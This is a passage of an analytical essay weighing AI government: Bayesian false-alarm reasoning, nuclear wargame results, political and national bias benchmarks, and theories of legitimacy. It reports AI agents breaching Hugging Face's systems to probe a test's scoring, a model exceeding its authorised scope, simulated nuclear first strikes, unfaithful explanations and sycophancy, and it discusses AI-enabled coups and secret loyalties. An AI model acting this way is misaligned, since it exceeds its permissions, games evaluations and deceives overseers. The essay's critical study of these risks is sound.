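On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the warning was real. He reported a malfunction, because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and he knew that the satellite system was new and not fully trustworthy. Ground radar later found nothing. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

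People often cite Petrov's story as an argument for keeping a human in charge, since the machine was wrong and the human was right to doubt it. But Petrov later said he had never been sure, and he thought colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. The machine that failed was a sensor with a fixed program, which couldn't assess whether an attack made sense, as a modern AI could.

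How much to trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is one in a million. The warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful night in 10,000. In ten billion such nights there would be 10,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 9,900, and about a million false alarms. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore

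9,900 / (9,900 + 1,000,000) ≈ 1 per cent.

A system that sounds almost perfect would be wrong 99 times out of 100 when it raised the alarm, because attacks are so much rarer than its errors. An AI could do this calculation instantly and without panic, which is a real advantage over a frightened officer. The difficult part is choosing the starting probability. With the same system, the result changes as follows:

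| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

In September 1983 the chance of an attack was higher than usual, because relations between the superpowers were very bad and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people earlier that month. If the chance was one in 10,000 that night, Petrov's alarm was as likely to be true as false. His point about the number of missiles would make an attack less likely. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the chance of an attack would fall from 50 to about 2 per cent.

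A second warning system helps even more if its errors are independent of the first's. If the chance of an attack was one in a million before any alarm, alarms from both the satellites and an equally accurate radar would raise it to 99 per cent. If the radar stayed silent, the chance would be only about one in 10,000. But if the same AI model interpreted both sets of signals and advised the leaders, one flaw in it could cause the same mistake at every stage. Petrov's doubts were useful partly because he didn't judge the threat by the same method as the satellite system.

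Payne's scenario about a feared first strike put models in a position similar to Petrov's. Each side read that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack and might launch within hours. In its game against Gemini, Claude noted that its intelligence reports had significant gaps and that acting on them could start the war it was trying to prevent. It began by returning its forces to their original positions, and eventually won. Against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched a full-scale nuclear attack on turn 4. By then GPT-5.2 had signalled a final nuclear warning for three turns in a row, so Gemini had more evidence than the first warning alone. Still, an AI can reason like Petrov or do the opposite, and a government would need to know which to expect before it gave an AI his job.

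### Why practice for rare catastrophes is scarce

Forecasters improve by checking their predictions against what happens. Companies that build AI forecasters also use past events, according to the Hindustan Times. They give a system only the data available before an event, see how well it predicts the event, and adjust it. Neither method works for a nuclear war between great powers, because there has never been one. Forecasters can learn from a few near misses, but each was different, and historians disagree about how dangerous some of them were.

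Forecasting scores are also nearly useless for very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an attack tonight at one in a thousand and another at one in a million. If no attack comes, their Brier scores differ by about 0.000001, so it would take an enormous number of nights without an attack to find out which forecaster was better. Yet in the false-alarm calculation, the chance of attack after an alarm is 91 per cent with the first estimate and 1 per cent with the second. AI can therefore match the best human forecasters in tournaments without anyone knowing whether its estimate before an alarm would be right in a nuclear crisis.

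Language models have to learn about nuclear crises from what people have written, including history, strategy and fiction. Payne suggests that Cold War writings that treat small nuclear weapons as usable may help explain why the models used them so readily. He also suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Simulated crises can provide more practice, but a model trained on them would learn their rules. If those rules were like the ones in Payne's game, it would learn that escalation wins.

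Testing has a similar limit. If a system's chance of causing a catastrophe is the same every year, a tester would need about 300,000 years of realistic trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that this chance is below one in 100,000. Computers can simulate that many years, but nobody can check that the simulations resemble the crises that would occur. An adversary would also look for situations the testers left out.

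Humans have the same problem. By 2026, the world had gone 81 years without a second nuclear war. At 95 per cent confidence, the same calculation rules out only a constant annual chance above about 3.6 per cent. Even that limit may be too low, because nobody would be here to count the years if one of the near misses had ended civilisation. The record is therefore weak evidence that people manage nuclear weapons safely, and Macias is right not to rely on it. But human governments built it up in real crises, against opponents who were trying to deceive them. An AI government would start with no such record, and each time its developers replaced the model, they would have to work out how much of the old model's record still applied.

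## Whose aims an AI government would serve

Good judgement benefits the public only if the ruler uses it on the public's behalf. Macias expects an AI ruler to do so because it would belong to no human faction. But the AI could have aims that nobody intended, serve whoever controls it, or have picked up political and national leanings in training. Even an AI with none of these faults would have to decide what to do when people want incompatible things.

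### Aims nobody intended

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, the agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

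In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report based on one by the Wall Street Journal.

Nothing suggests that the agents held a grudge against Hugging Face or favoured a faction, so in that sense they were as impartial as Macias expects. They attacked the company anyway because doing so seemed useful for their task. An AI without partisan interests can still harm people while pursuing a task.

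These cases don't show that AI systems are hostile to people or want to rule them. OpenAI had given its agents a hacking task, so breaking into computers was close to what it had asked them to do. A system that allocates vaccines would have less reason to break into computers. A system with lawful authority would also have less need to break rules, since it could order officials to hand over whatever it wanted.

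But lawful authority would also make unintended aims harder to notice. The attack on Hugging Face was plainly wrong because the agents had no right to be there. A governing AI could pursue an aim that nobody intended through ordinary orders and budgets. The public measures a government's performance through statistics offices, auditors and elections, and an AI with authority over the people who run them could change the results without breaking into anything.

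The Astra case matters most for bounded AI authority, because a mandate limits what a system is authorised to do. If the law let a system close the borders for fourteen days at a time, and the system didn't reliably respect the purpose of that limit, it might declare a new outbreak every fortnight. The tests did catch the fault before the model's release, and OpenAI gave up a planned product as a result, which is how testing should work. But the company was testing its own model, and a legislature would need to see such results for itself before granting a mandate.

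### Control by a few people

An AI that did exactly what its controllers wanted would not pursue unintended aims, but everyone else would depend on what the controllers wanted. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter would not need anyone's cooperation.

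The report describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him rather than the law. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which the model could pass on to later models it helped build. Or the leaders of an AI company could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack on a scale no opponent could match.

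An AI government would make all of this easier, because the state would already have replaced its officials with AI, legally and perhaps with public approval. Whoever could change the system's aims would not have to win over each ministry.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a slower route to the same result, one that would not require a coup. Throughout history, the rich and powerful have depended on the rest of the population for labour, new ideas and military strength. Carvalho argues that capable AI and robots would gradually end this dependence, and with it the elite's reasons to support public education or a basic income. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

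Developers could train AI systems to refuse, as the Alpha unit did. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 24 American and Chinese models refuse requests for help with gaining power. The models refused 3 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 24 per cent of requests to take it from someone else. The refusal rate for taking power rose from 14 per cent when the target was an individual to 41 per cent when it was a whole society. The models therefore seem to treat larger seizures of power as worse, but they still gave significant help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society.

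That is less alarming than it sounds, because the requests didn't specify any means, and a user can often take power lawfully, for instance by winning an election. The models also gave only written advice. Still, the most compliant model refused just 1 per cent of all the requests about power, and the least compliant refused 35 per cent, so a plotter with a choice of models could pick one that rarely refused.

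The Forethought report recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, setting rules that forbid them from helping with coups, and sharing access to the most capable systems so that several groups can check each other. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an international project could build the governing AI, or that governments could hand over power only to several companies' models acting by consensus, with investigators checking for collusion.

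Requiring consensus among models would be a good defence against a loyalty hidden in one of them, because the others would not share it, but a weak defence against faults they have in common. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave Swiss policy questions to models from many developers and compared their answers with those of elected politicians. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement averaged 92.3 among leading models from 19 families and 88.6 among Swiss politicians of the same party, so a council of such models would be less diverse than a single party's members of parliament.

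### AI rule compared with rule by a few

In another 2025 essay, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Davidson argues that a human who used AI to take over the world could rule worse than an AI that took over. Developers train AI models to be honest and considerate, whereas people often fall short of their own moral standards. People who seize power are also likely to be more ruthless than average. Carvalho similarly warns that "AI oligarchy and tyranny may not be much better than AI Armageddon".

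An AI that seized power would show that its training had failed, so its earlier good behavior would be poor evidence of how it would rule. Its aims might include nothing that people value, whereas human tyrants want at least some things that other people want, such as company, art and a habitable planet. Human tyrants also die, and their successors sometimes rule less harshly, as Khrushchev did after Stalin. But a tyrant with capable AI could have it enforce his wishes after his death.

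If the only goal is to avoid extinction, rule by a small human group is probably safer, because its members would want to survive. If the goal is to avoid any existential catastrophe, the difference is smaller, since a permanent tyranny would also count as one.

An AI that people chose to install would be a better prospect than the AI in Davidson's comparison, because it would not have shown itself disobedient by seizing power. However, people would first have to build and train it, which would give a small group its best opportunity to secretly make the AI loyal to them. The public might then believe it had chosen an impartial ruler when the AI actually served that group.

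The two dangers also call for conflicting safeguards. A system that always obeys its operators is less likely to escape their control, but it is also an ideal tool for a coup. Having the system refuse unlawful orders protects the public from its operators, but it then has to judge for itself which orders are unlawful, and it may judge badly. Making an AI corrigible therefore requires deciding whose corrections it should accept. Anyone who could correct an AI government alone would be the ruler. Requiring several institutions with different interests to agree on corrections makes a coup harder, but it also makes an emergency shutdown harder.

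### Political leanings

Most studies find that chatbots lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play conversations and placed seven moderately left of centre. The exception was xAI's Grok, whose answers varied so much that its slight average lean to the right could have been chance. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also finds that larger models tend to give left-wing and libertarian answers, but doesn't take this as proof that every model has a stable ideology.

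Barmettler gives the best reason for doubting that models have a consistent political outlook. The 66 models that answered a Swiss policy questionnaire agreed most with left-wing parties. He then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Their votes mostly agreed best with centre and centre-right parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it would vote.

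Two of the models, Grok and Mistral, rejected 94 and 83 per cent of the proposals respectively, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative. This bias towards the status quo would be a flaw in an AI government if Ord is right that existential security requires major changes to institutions. Mistral also gave the same answer in all four of Switzerland's national languages only half the time, while GPT-5.4 did so 98 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums, but it may have memorised some of these results from its training data, so the models' move to the centre may partly reflect what Swiss voters had already decided.

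A model's political answers can also depend on who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only what the asker said about themselves. They conclude that such tests partly measure how a model adapts to whoever seems to be asking. An AI that adapts in this way would have no fixed party and would tend to agree with whoever had access to it.

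### How models treat different states

If an AI had to keep the peace between nuclear powers, its leanings for or against particular countries would matter more than its party politics. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) used 722 UN Security Council records to test four models for bias in how they treated the Council's five permanent members. All four models were small or fairly old by late 2026.

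In one test, each model voted as the representative of each country on 66 draft resolutions that the Council had failed to adopt, and the researchers compared its votes with the real ones. A model gained a point for supporting a draft that the country had opposed, and half a point for a one-step error in the same direction, such as supporting a draft on which the country had abstained. It lost points for errors in the other direction, so a score of zero would mean no overall lean. Every model scored between 13 and 25 for the United States, Britain and France, making them look more cooperative than they had been. GPT-4o-mini scored −30 for both China and Russia, while the other three models scored between about −5 and 9.

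This is the most convincing of the study's five tests because its results can be compared with a real voting record. In another test, the researchers told the models that one permanent member had vetoed each of about 650 resolutions, all of which the Council had in fact adopted, and asked which member it was. Mistral named Russia 584 times and never named Britain. The researchers count this as a bias against Russia, since no country had vetoed any of them. But Russia and the Soviet Union have cast more vetoes than any other member, so someone with no bias might also guess Russia.

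A study of the UN General Assembly seems to show the opposite lean. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to judge the texts of 5,555 resolutions from 1946 to 2025 on which countries had disagreed. He told the models to judge each text on its content and not to represent any country. He then compared the models with the Security Council's permanent members, using a method that gives more weight to the votes that best separate countries.

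| Model | Supported, of all 5,555 | Supported, of the 2,104 that the US opposed and China and Russia backed | Closest permanent member since 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% | Russia |
| Gemini | 88.5% | 83.4% | Russia |
| Claude Sonnet | 77.8% | 65.2% | Russia |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 36.1% | France |

All four models were furthest from the United States, including the three American ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was closer to France than to China. General Assembly resolutions usually declare principles that are hard to reject, so these results do not show that the American models support Russian policy. For example, all four models supported a resolution on the right to food that passed by 187 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Chupilkin suggests that models learn from texts full of such principles, while states often act against them. This could also explain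 part of the Security Council result, if the models predicted that Western countries would vote for the principles they profess.

Taking principles at face value is a weakness in a ruler. For example, all four models supported a resolution that called for preventing an arms race in space. Fifty countries voted against the resolution, which also welcomed a draft treaty that China and Russia had introduced. A government that approved 97 per cent of the well-worded texts it received would give the people who wrote them a great deal of power.

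Developers can also give a model national leanings, intentionally or not. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small models before and after post-training, when developers shape how a model answers after it has learned from a huge body of text. They described disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven models showed little preference before post-training. Afterwards, Alibaba's Qwen favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1, and no other model clearly favoured China. Six of the seven models moved in the direction the researchers associated with the developer's country or region, though a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight.

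Other studies disagree about how much the developer's country matters. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, found that it mattered about as much as the language of the question, and that every model gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Mandarin. Martorell and colleagues found no effect of the developer's country. Both American and Chinese models were slightly more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others, though refusal rates differed by less than two percentage points when the researchers swapped the American and Chinese sides.

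An AI can treat countries differently without being biased. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of their answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The researchers warn against calling this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models took these into account. Many of the answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A national adviser should adapt to its client in this way, but an AI that governed several rival countries couldn't, because it would have to decide which of their doctrines to keep.

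These results give Macias little support. Qwen favoured China whether Bladon and Bent questioned it in English, French or Chinese, which comes close to a consistent national loyalty. Across the studies, answers also depended on the language, who asked, the drafting and the developer's training. Rival governments would have good reason to check a shared AI for a loyalty its developers had trained into it.

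### What "everyone's interests" could mean

Even if developers removed all these leanings and the AI sincerely tried to serve everyone, it would still need a rule for when people disagree about risk, liberty and what they owe future generations. It could follow fixed human values, act on a bargain among moral views, or keep reflecting on morality and follow its own conclusions.

Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval, contains something like all of these. Anthropic hopes that Claude will follow a true universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would reach as they developed, and if there is no such consensus either, the ideals in the guidance itself. But these standards can lead to different decisions, so an AI government would need to know which one applied before it could act.

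Consider a proposal to accept permanent surveillance in return for a lower risk of engineered pandemics. Suppose the annual hazard of a pandemic from which civilisation never recovers is 0.1 per cent, and the AI could reduce it to 0.02 per cent by monitoring every laboratory, every order for synthetic DNA, and everyone's messages and movements, for ever. The risk over a century would fall from 9.5 to 2 per cent. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

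Even people who care only about existential risk could disagree about this. Surveillance on that scale would help a tyrant stay in power permanently, and permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe. If the surveillance added more than 0.08 per cent a year to the chance of such a tyranny, it would increase the total risk. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough, so the AI would have to guess.

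**Fixed human values.** An AI that followed today's values would be fairly predictable, and people could compare its decisions with what they had asked for. But most people have never decided how much privacy they would give up to reduce a century's risk by 7.5 percentage points, and what they say depends on what has happened recently. Six weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States Senate voted 98 to 1 for the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. In 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which the government had justified under that law. An AI whose values were fixed in October 2001 might have kept the programme for ever. If developers fixed an AI's values just after a terrible pandemic, it would probably accept the surveillance proposal, and nobody could persuade it to stop once the fear had passed.

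**A bargain among moral views.** If there are no objective moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that the AI act as though a parliament of moral theories were making the decision. Each theory would have seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after careful reflection. In the essay's example, 50 per cent of the seats go to totalism, which judges a population by its total welfare. Totalists would care enormously about the future generations that a pandemic could prevent, so they would accept a lot of surveillance unless they thought it likely to end in tyranny.

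Another 30 per cent of the seats go to a person-affecting view, which in its usual form implies there is no moral reason to create extra happy people. Its members would mainly weigh the danger to people who will exist anyway against those people's loss of privacy. The surveillance would reduce each such person's yearly risk of death by at most 0.08 percentage points. The last 20 per cent go to critical-level theories, on which an extra life is good only if its welfare is above a certain level. If constant monitoring pushed most lives below that level, a long future of such lives would be worse than none, and these members would vote against the surveillance.

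The parties could probably make a deal. Suppose monitoring only laboratories and DNA orders would reduce the annual hazard to 0.04 per cent. The risk over a century would then be 3.9 per cent, so totalists would get most of the safety they wanted, and everyone's messages and movements would stay private. Bargaining is better than a simple majority vote for reaching such compromises, because each side can give way on what it cares about least.

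The allocation of seats is the weak point. All three theories in the example are about the value of populations, and none holds that people who aren't suspected of anything have a right not to be watched, however large the benefits of watching them. Someone who believes in that right would have no vote on the surveillance proposal. The AI would also have to predict what people would believe after careful reflection. Nobody could check those predictions, so any bias the AI had could affect the result through the way it allocated seats.

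**Continued moral reflection.** Bentham's Bulldog prefers an AI that looks for moral truths and acts on what it finds, even if most people disagree. Such an AI might discover that people value privacy too much, or far too little. It could also end the surveillance later if its moral views changed, which an AI with fixed values could not do. But nobody would know in advance what they were agreeing to. If the AI imposed the surveillance, people could not easily tell whether it had discovered a moral truth, made a mistake or followed a bias from its training.

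The essay has a reply to people who would dislike the AI's conclusions. If you would refuse a drink if you knew more about it, perhaps because it is poisoned, you already have a reason not to drink it. Likewise, if you would accept surveillance after ideal reflection, you already have a reason to accept it. But the drinker is wrong about a fact, as a laboratory test could show. Two people can agree on every fact about pandemics and still disagree about how much freedom is worth, and no test would show which of them an ideal thinker would side with. Bentham's Bulldog would ask the AI whether its conclusions are objectively true, but its answer would be only as reliable as the earlier test of its philosophical ability.

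The essay also offers a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and the AI applies its own moral conclusions to the rest of the universe. This might settle arguments about distant galaxies but doesn't help with the surveillance proposal, because the laboratories and the people under surveillance are on Earth.

Limiting an AI's authority makes the problem more manageable. A legislature could agree on the narrower deal itself, assign an AI system to screen DNA orders, and require a new vote every five years to renew the mandate. The AI would have to carry out the mandate faithfully, but unlike an AI that governed in place of humans, it would not have to decide for everyone how much freedom is worth.

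## Whether better decisions give a right to rule

Macias would let an AI govern if it judged better than any cabinet and sincerely tried to serve everyone, because he infers its legitimacy from its abilities. Yet skill alone doesn't usually entitle anybody to give orders. A surgeon may be right that a colleague has chosen the worse of two operations, but that doesn't entitle her to take over his patient. A ruler claims far more authority than she would, since it claims that it may use force against people who disobey and that they ought to obey even when they disagree. Philosophers have argued for some 2,400 years about whether superior knowledge could support such a claim.

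### The case for rule by the competent

In the *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship. The owner is strong but short-sighted and slightly deaf, and knows little about the sea. The sailors fight over who should steer, although none of them has learned to navigate, and they mock the one true navigator as a stargazer. Plato wanted philosophers to rule the city, after an education lasting until they were fifty. He knew that knowledge would not be enough, so he also forbade these guardians private property and families, which might give them interests apart from the city's. Macias's AI is like these guardians because it has no party, class or nation to favour.

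The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a modern version of the argument in *Against Democracy* (2016) by comparing voters to a jury. If jurors convict a defendant without listening to the evidence, they wrong him, and nobody should enforce their verdict. An electorate also decides matters of life and liberty, and many voters know very little about them. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to have incompetent bodies exercise power over them. His term for rule by the knowledgeable is "epistocracy". The forms he considers include a test for voters, extra votes for the well informed, and a council of informed citizens with a veto over new laws, all of which are much less radical than handing the decisions to an AI.

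Brennan thinks democracy, like a hammer, is valuable only for what it does. Richard Arneson defends a similar view in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003). He argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of power over other people, and that the right system is whichever produces the best results over time. On this view, an AI government that cut existential risk by 90% and did no worse in other ways would need no further justification for ruling.

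It is difficult to decide what counts as a good result. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no established science for determining what goal a governing system should optimise. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, so the argument from results is strong for a system that only has to prevent accidental missile launches. It is weaker for a system that also decides how much liberty to give up for safety, because people who disagree about that will also disagree about whether the system is doing well.

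Joseph Raz connects results to obedience more carefully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his account, someone normally has authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following their orders than by following your own judgement. During an outbreak, a traveller who doesn't want to spread the disease can't tell whether she carries it. If orders from the AI system that closes borders would more reliably keep her from infecting people than her own guesses would, she ought to obey them, even when she thinks they are mistaken. If she reconsidered the question every time, she would lose the benefit of the system's better judgement.

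Authority of this kind varies with the person and the subject. Raz notes that a government's authority over the safety of drugs may not extend to an expert pharmacologist. He also makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly, and democrats can argue that this covers a people's choice of its own laws. And as Rost reads Raz, the subjects must still be able to judge the authority's record for themselves. An AI that closed borders several times a year would soon have a record to judge, but one in charge of nuclear weapons would not, because the events that would test its judgement are so rare. Raz's account therefore supports bounded AI authority in a field with frequent, visible results much better than it supports a handoff of government to AI.

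### From expert to boss

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the American political scientist Robert Dahl argued that citizens had in practice left nuclear strategy to a small group of guardians without ever deciding to. He set out the general case against guardianship in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Guardians would need to understand what is good for people, want to bring it about, and know how. A missile expert has some of the technical knowledge, but she can't work out from it how many lives a country should risk to stay independent.

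Some of Dahl's doubts are about human beings. He thought that no group had shown the necessary knowledge and virtue, and that power tends to corrupt those who hold it. Much of his objection would still apply to a superintelligent AI, even though, as Rost observes, such an AI might seem to meet a standard that no human could. People would still have to pick the guardian without any agreed test of moral knowledge. Dahl also distinguished delegating a decision from giving up control. A patient who follows her doctor's advice can get a second opinion or stop the treatment, but a guardian's subjects have no such choice. And he valued self-government partly because people become more responsible by practising it, which they couldn't do if a machine made the important decisions, however well.

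In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that political questions can have right answers and that some people know them better than others. He denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule, and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. In his view, power over people needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view among them, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

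Expertise creates a kind of authority over what people should believe, which is different from a right to rule. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses a definition of an epistemic authority as something that a person correctly believes has superior knowledge in a given field. If the AI in the border example meets this definition for ministers, they should believe its estimate of a 30 per cent chance that somebody made the pathogen. They can still keep the border open because thousands of patients depend on imported medicines. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) describes a similar gap in the case for AI government. An AI may detect more errors than people do, but we would need a further argument to show that it should choose which errors matter.

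Brennan's answer to Estlund is that he only needs to show that incompetence takes away the right to rule, not that knowledge gives anyone that right. This is a good defence of limits on voters, but it doesn't justify putting an AI in office. When a judge dismisses a jury for misconduct, the defendant gets a new trial, not a verdict from the cleverest person in the courtroom. An advocate of AI rule could reply that somebody has to govern and that it may as well be the most competent candidate. But this again justifies rule by its results, and people would still disagree about which results are good.

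### Reasons that citizens can assess

John Rawls held in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably endorse. On such basic matters, officials owe citizens reasons they can understand and assess whatever their religion or philosophy. The morally reflective AI that Bentham's Bulldog wants could easily violate this requirement, because it would act on its own moral conclusions even if most people rejected them. An AI that followed a constitution written by humans might satisfy the requirement if it could make its reasons clear.

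In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher worried that algorithms might make better decisions in ways that people couldn't understand or take part in. He used "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He considered resisting such systems and adapting to them, for example by having humans review their decisions, but he wasn't confident that either would work.

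Today's models explain themselves fluently, but their explanations may be false. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two older models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified their answers without mentioning the pattern.

Ministers also give reasons that aren't their real ones. But journalists and opponents, being human too, know a good deal about what motivates a minister. Rost argues that theories of legitimacy have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly equal minds. If an AI were far more capable than its citizens, they might find its arguments convincing without being able to tell whether those arguments were sound.

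### Equality and the benevolent master

Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), argues that a government must treat people as equals in a way they can see. Everyone's judgement is biased towards their own interests and experience. If some people decide for the rest, the others have reason to think their interests count for less. An equal vote gives them visible evidence that their interests count equally.

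Rule by AI would seem to fall short of what Christiano requires, even if no citizen had more power than another once it was in place. The people who trained the system would have had more influence than everybody else, and citizens would have to trust that the AI gave their interests equal weight. If it rationed vaccines by a calculation that nobody could follow, people in a village that received none couldn't tell whether they had been treated fairly or with contempt.

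Philip Pettit's objection would apply even if everyone could see that the AI was fair. In *Republicanism* (1997), he discusses a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master stays kind, so he has reason to flatter the master and watch his moods. Pettit calls this domination and defines freedom as its absence. In his later work, he argues that a state can make laws without dominating its citizens if they share control over it equally. By this standard, an AI government that nobody could dismiss would dominate its citizens even if it treated them well.

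An advocate might reply that an AI has no moods to watch, and that if it only applied fixed rules, living under it might be more like living with the weather than with a master. But someone would have written the rules, and that person would be the master if he could still change them. If nobody could change them, people would remain bound by his decisions even after he died.

A harder objection to answer is that domination is one evil among others, and that most people would rather live under a kind master than die in a nuclear war. Pettit's argument doesn't show that they are wrong. It does mean that people would lose something under AI rule even if it went perfectly, so its advocates have to show that the extra safety is worth the loss and that an AI that people could remove from power would be much less safe.

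None of these philosophers gives a reason to forbid all delegation to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal assume that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum. They conclude that handing certain forms of decision-making to AI would damage legitimacy, which doesn't rule out delegating others. Even this minimum would be hard to meet for an AI meant to prevent nuclear war, because the AI would have to restrain several countries at once and no world electorate exists to give it a mandate.

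*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) bases legitimacy on conditional authorisation within a community of relative equals. If people came to regard an AI as superintelligent, nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgement, and their authorisation would become unconditional in practice, even if the law stayed the same.

### Representatives, children and cancer drugs

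Bentham's Bulldog replies that societies already accept less than full participation. Voters elect representatives instead of deciding everything themselves, and few people object that children can't vote. We wouldn't insist that people who know nothing about cancer help choose which treatments to develop, yet most voters know little about what they are voting on. The blogger finds it plausible that political participation is valuable only for its results.

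Representation is the weakest of these comparisons. Voters can remove their representatives at the next election, and until then the representatives have to live under the laws they pass. After a permanent handoff to AI, people could not vote to take the power back.

The rule about children is closer to a handoff, because it excludes people for lack of judgement. But it excludes everyone only until the same age, so over a whole life nobody gets less of a say than anybody else. A permanent AI government would exclude adults for the rest of their lives.

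The example of cancer research supports delegating some decisions more than it supports handing over government. Scientists choose which molecules to test, but legislatures decide how much public money to spend, and patients decide whether to take a drug.

Another argument in the essay doesn't depend on human incompetence. Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital, and argues that giving them political rights would reduce the total amount of disenfranchisement, even though they would outvote us. If such minds come to exist and can suffer, they will have a strong claim to representation. But the claim would be just as strong if they were no wiser than humans, so it isn't an argument for rule by the wise. Giving digital minds the vote would also make elections easy to manipulate, because if every copy of a program had a vote, whoever could run the most copies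 on polling day would win.

The essay's last argument is about the stakes. Using Bostrom's very rough estimate of how many digital minds there could be, Bentham's Bulldog reckons that a handoff would benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost political power. The blogger adds that it would be worth disenfranchising one person to prevent a global war that would wipe out a continent.

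### Whether extreme danger changes the answer

Nearly everyone would agree that someone may take a vote away to prevent a war, but preventing a catastrophe doesn't give that person a right to govern. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm. The hiker does nothing wrong, but he owes the owner for the damage and has no right to stay once the storm is over. Similarly, an AI might be right to override a government for an hour to stop a mistaken missile launch, but have no right to decide anything afterward.

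Danger can also create a duty to obey. Estlund imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders a passenger to help with the injured. The passenger never agreed to take orders, but refusing would be wrong, and Estlund argues that a wrongful refusal doesn't release him from her authority. If it were equally wrong to refuse an AI's orders in a nuclear crisis, people might have to obey a ruler they had never chosen.

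This would require real danger, an AI able to reduce it, and no safer alternative. The passenger can see the wreckage and the injured people, but in a nuclear alarm there may be no one who knows whether the danger is real. The attendant's authority also covers only the rescue and ends once the ambulance crews take over.

In *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021), Mark Coeckelbergh considers an AI that rules in order to save humanity from climate change. The title refers to *Leviathan* (1651), in which Thomas Hobbes argued that people should submit to an absolute sovereign because the alternative was a war of everyone against everyone. Coeckelbergh doesn't accept that people must choose between freedom and survival. He thinks freedom is more than being left alone, and that people need one another and a liveable environment to exercise it. On this view, people could accept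 limits for the sake of their freedom, without an authoritarian machine to impose them.

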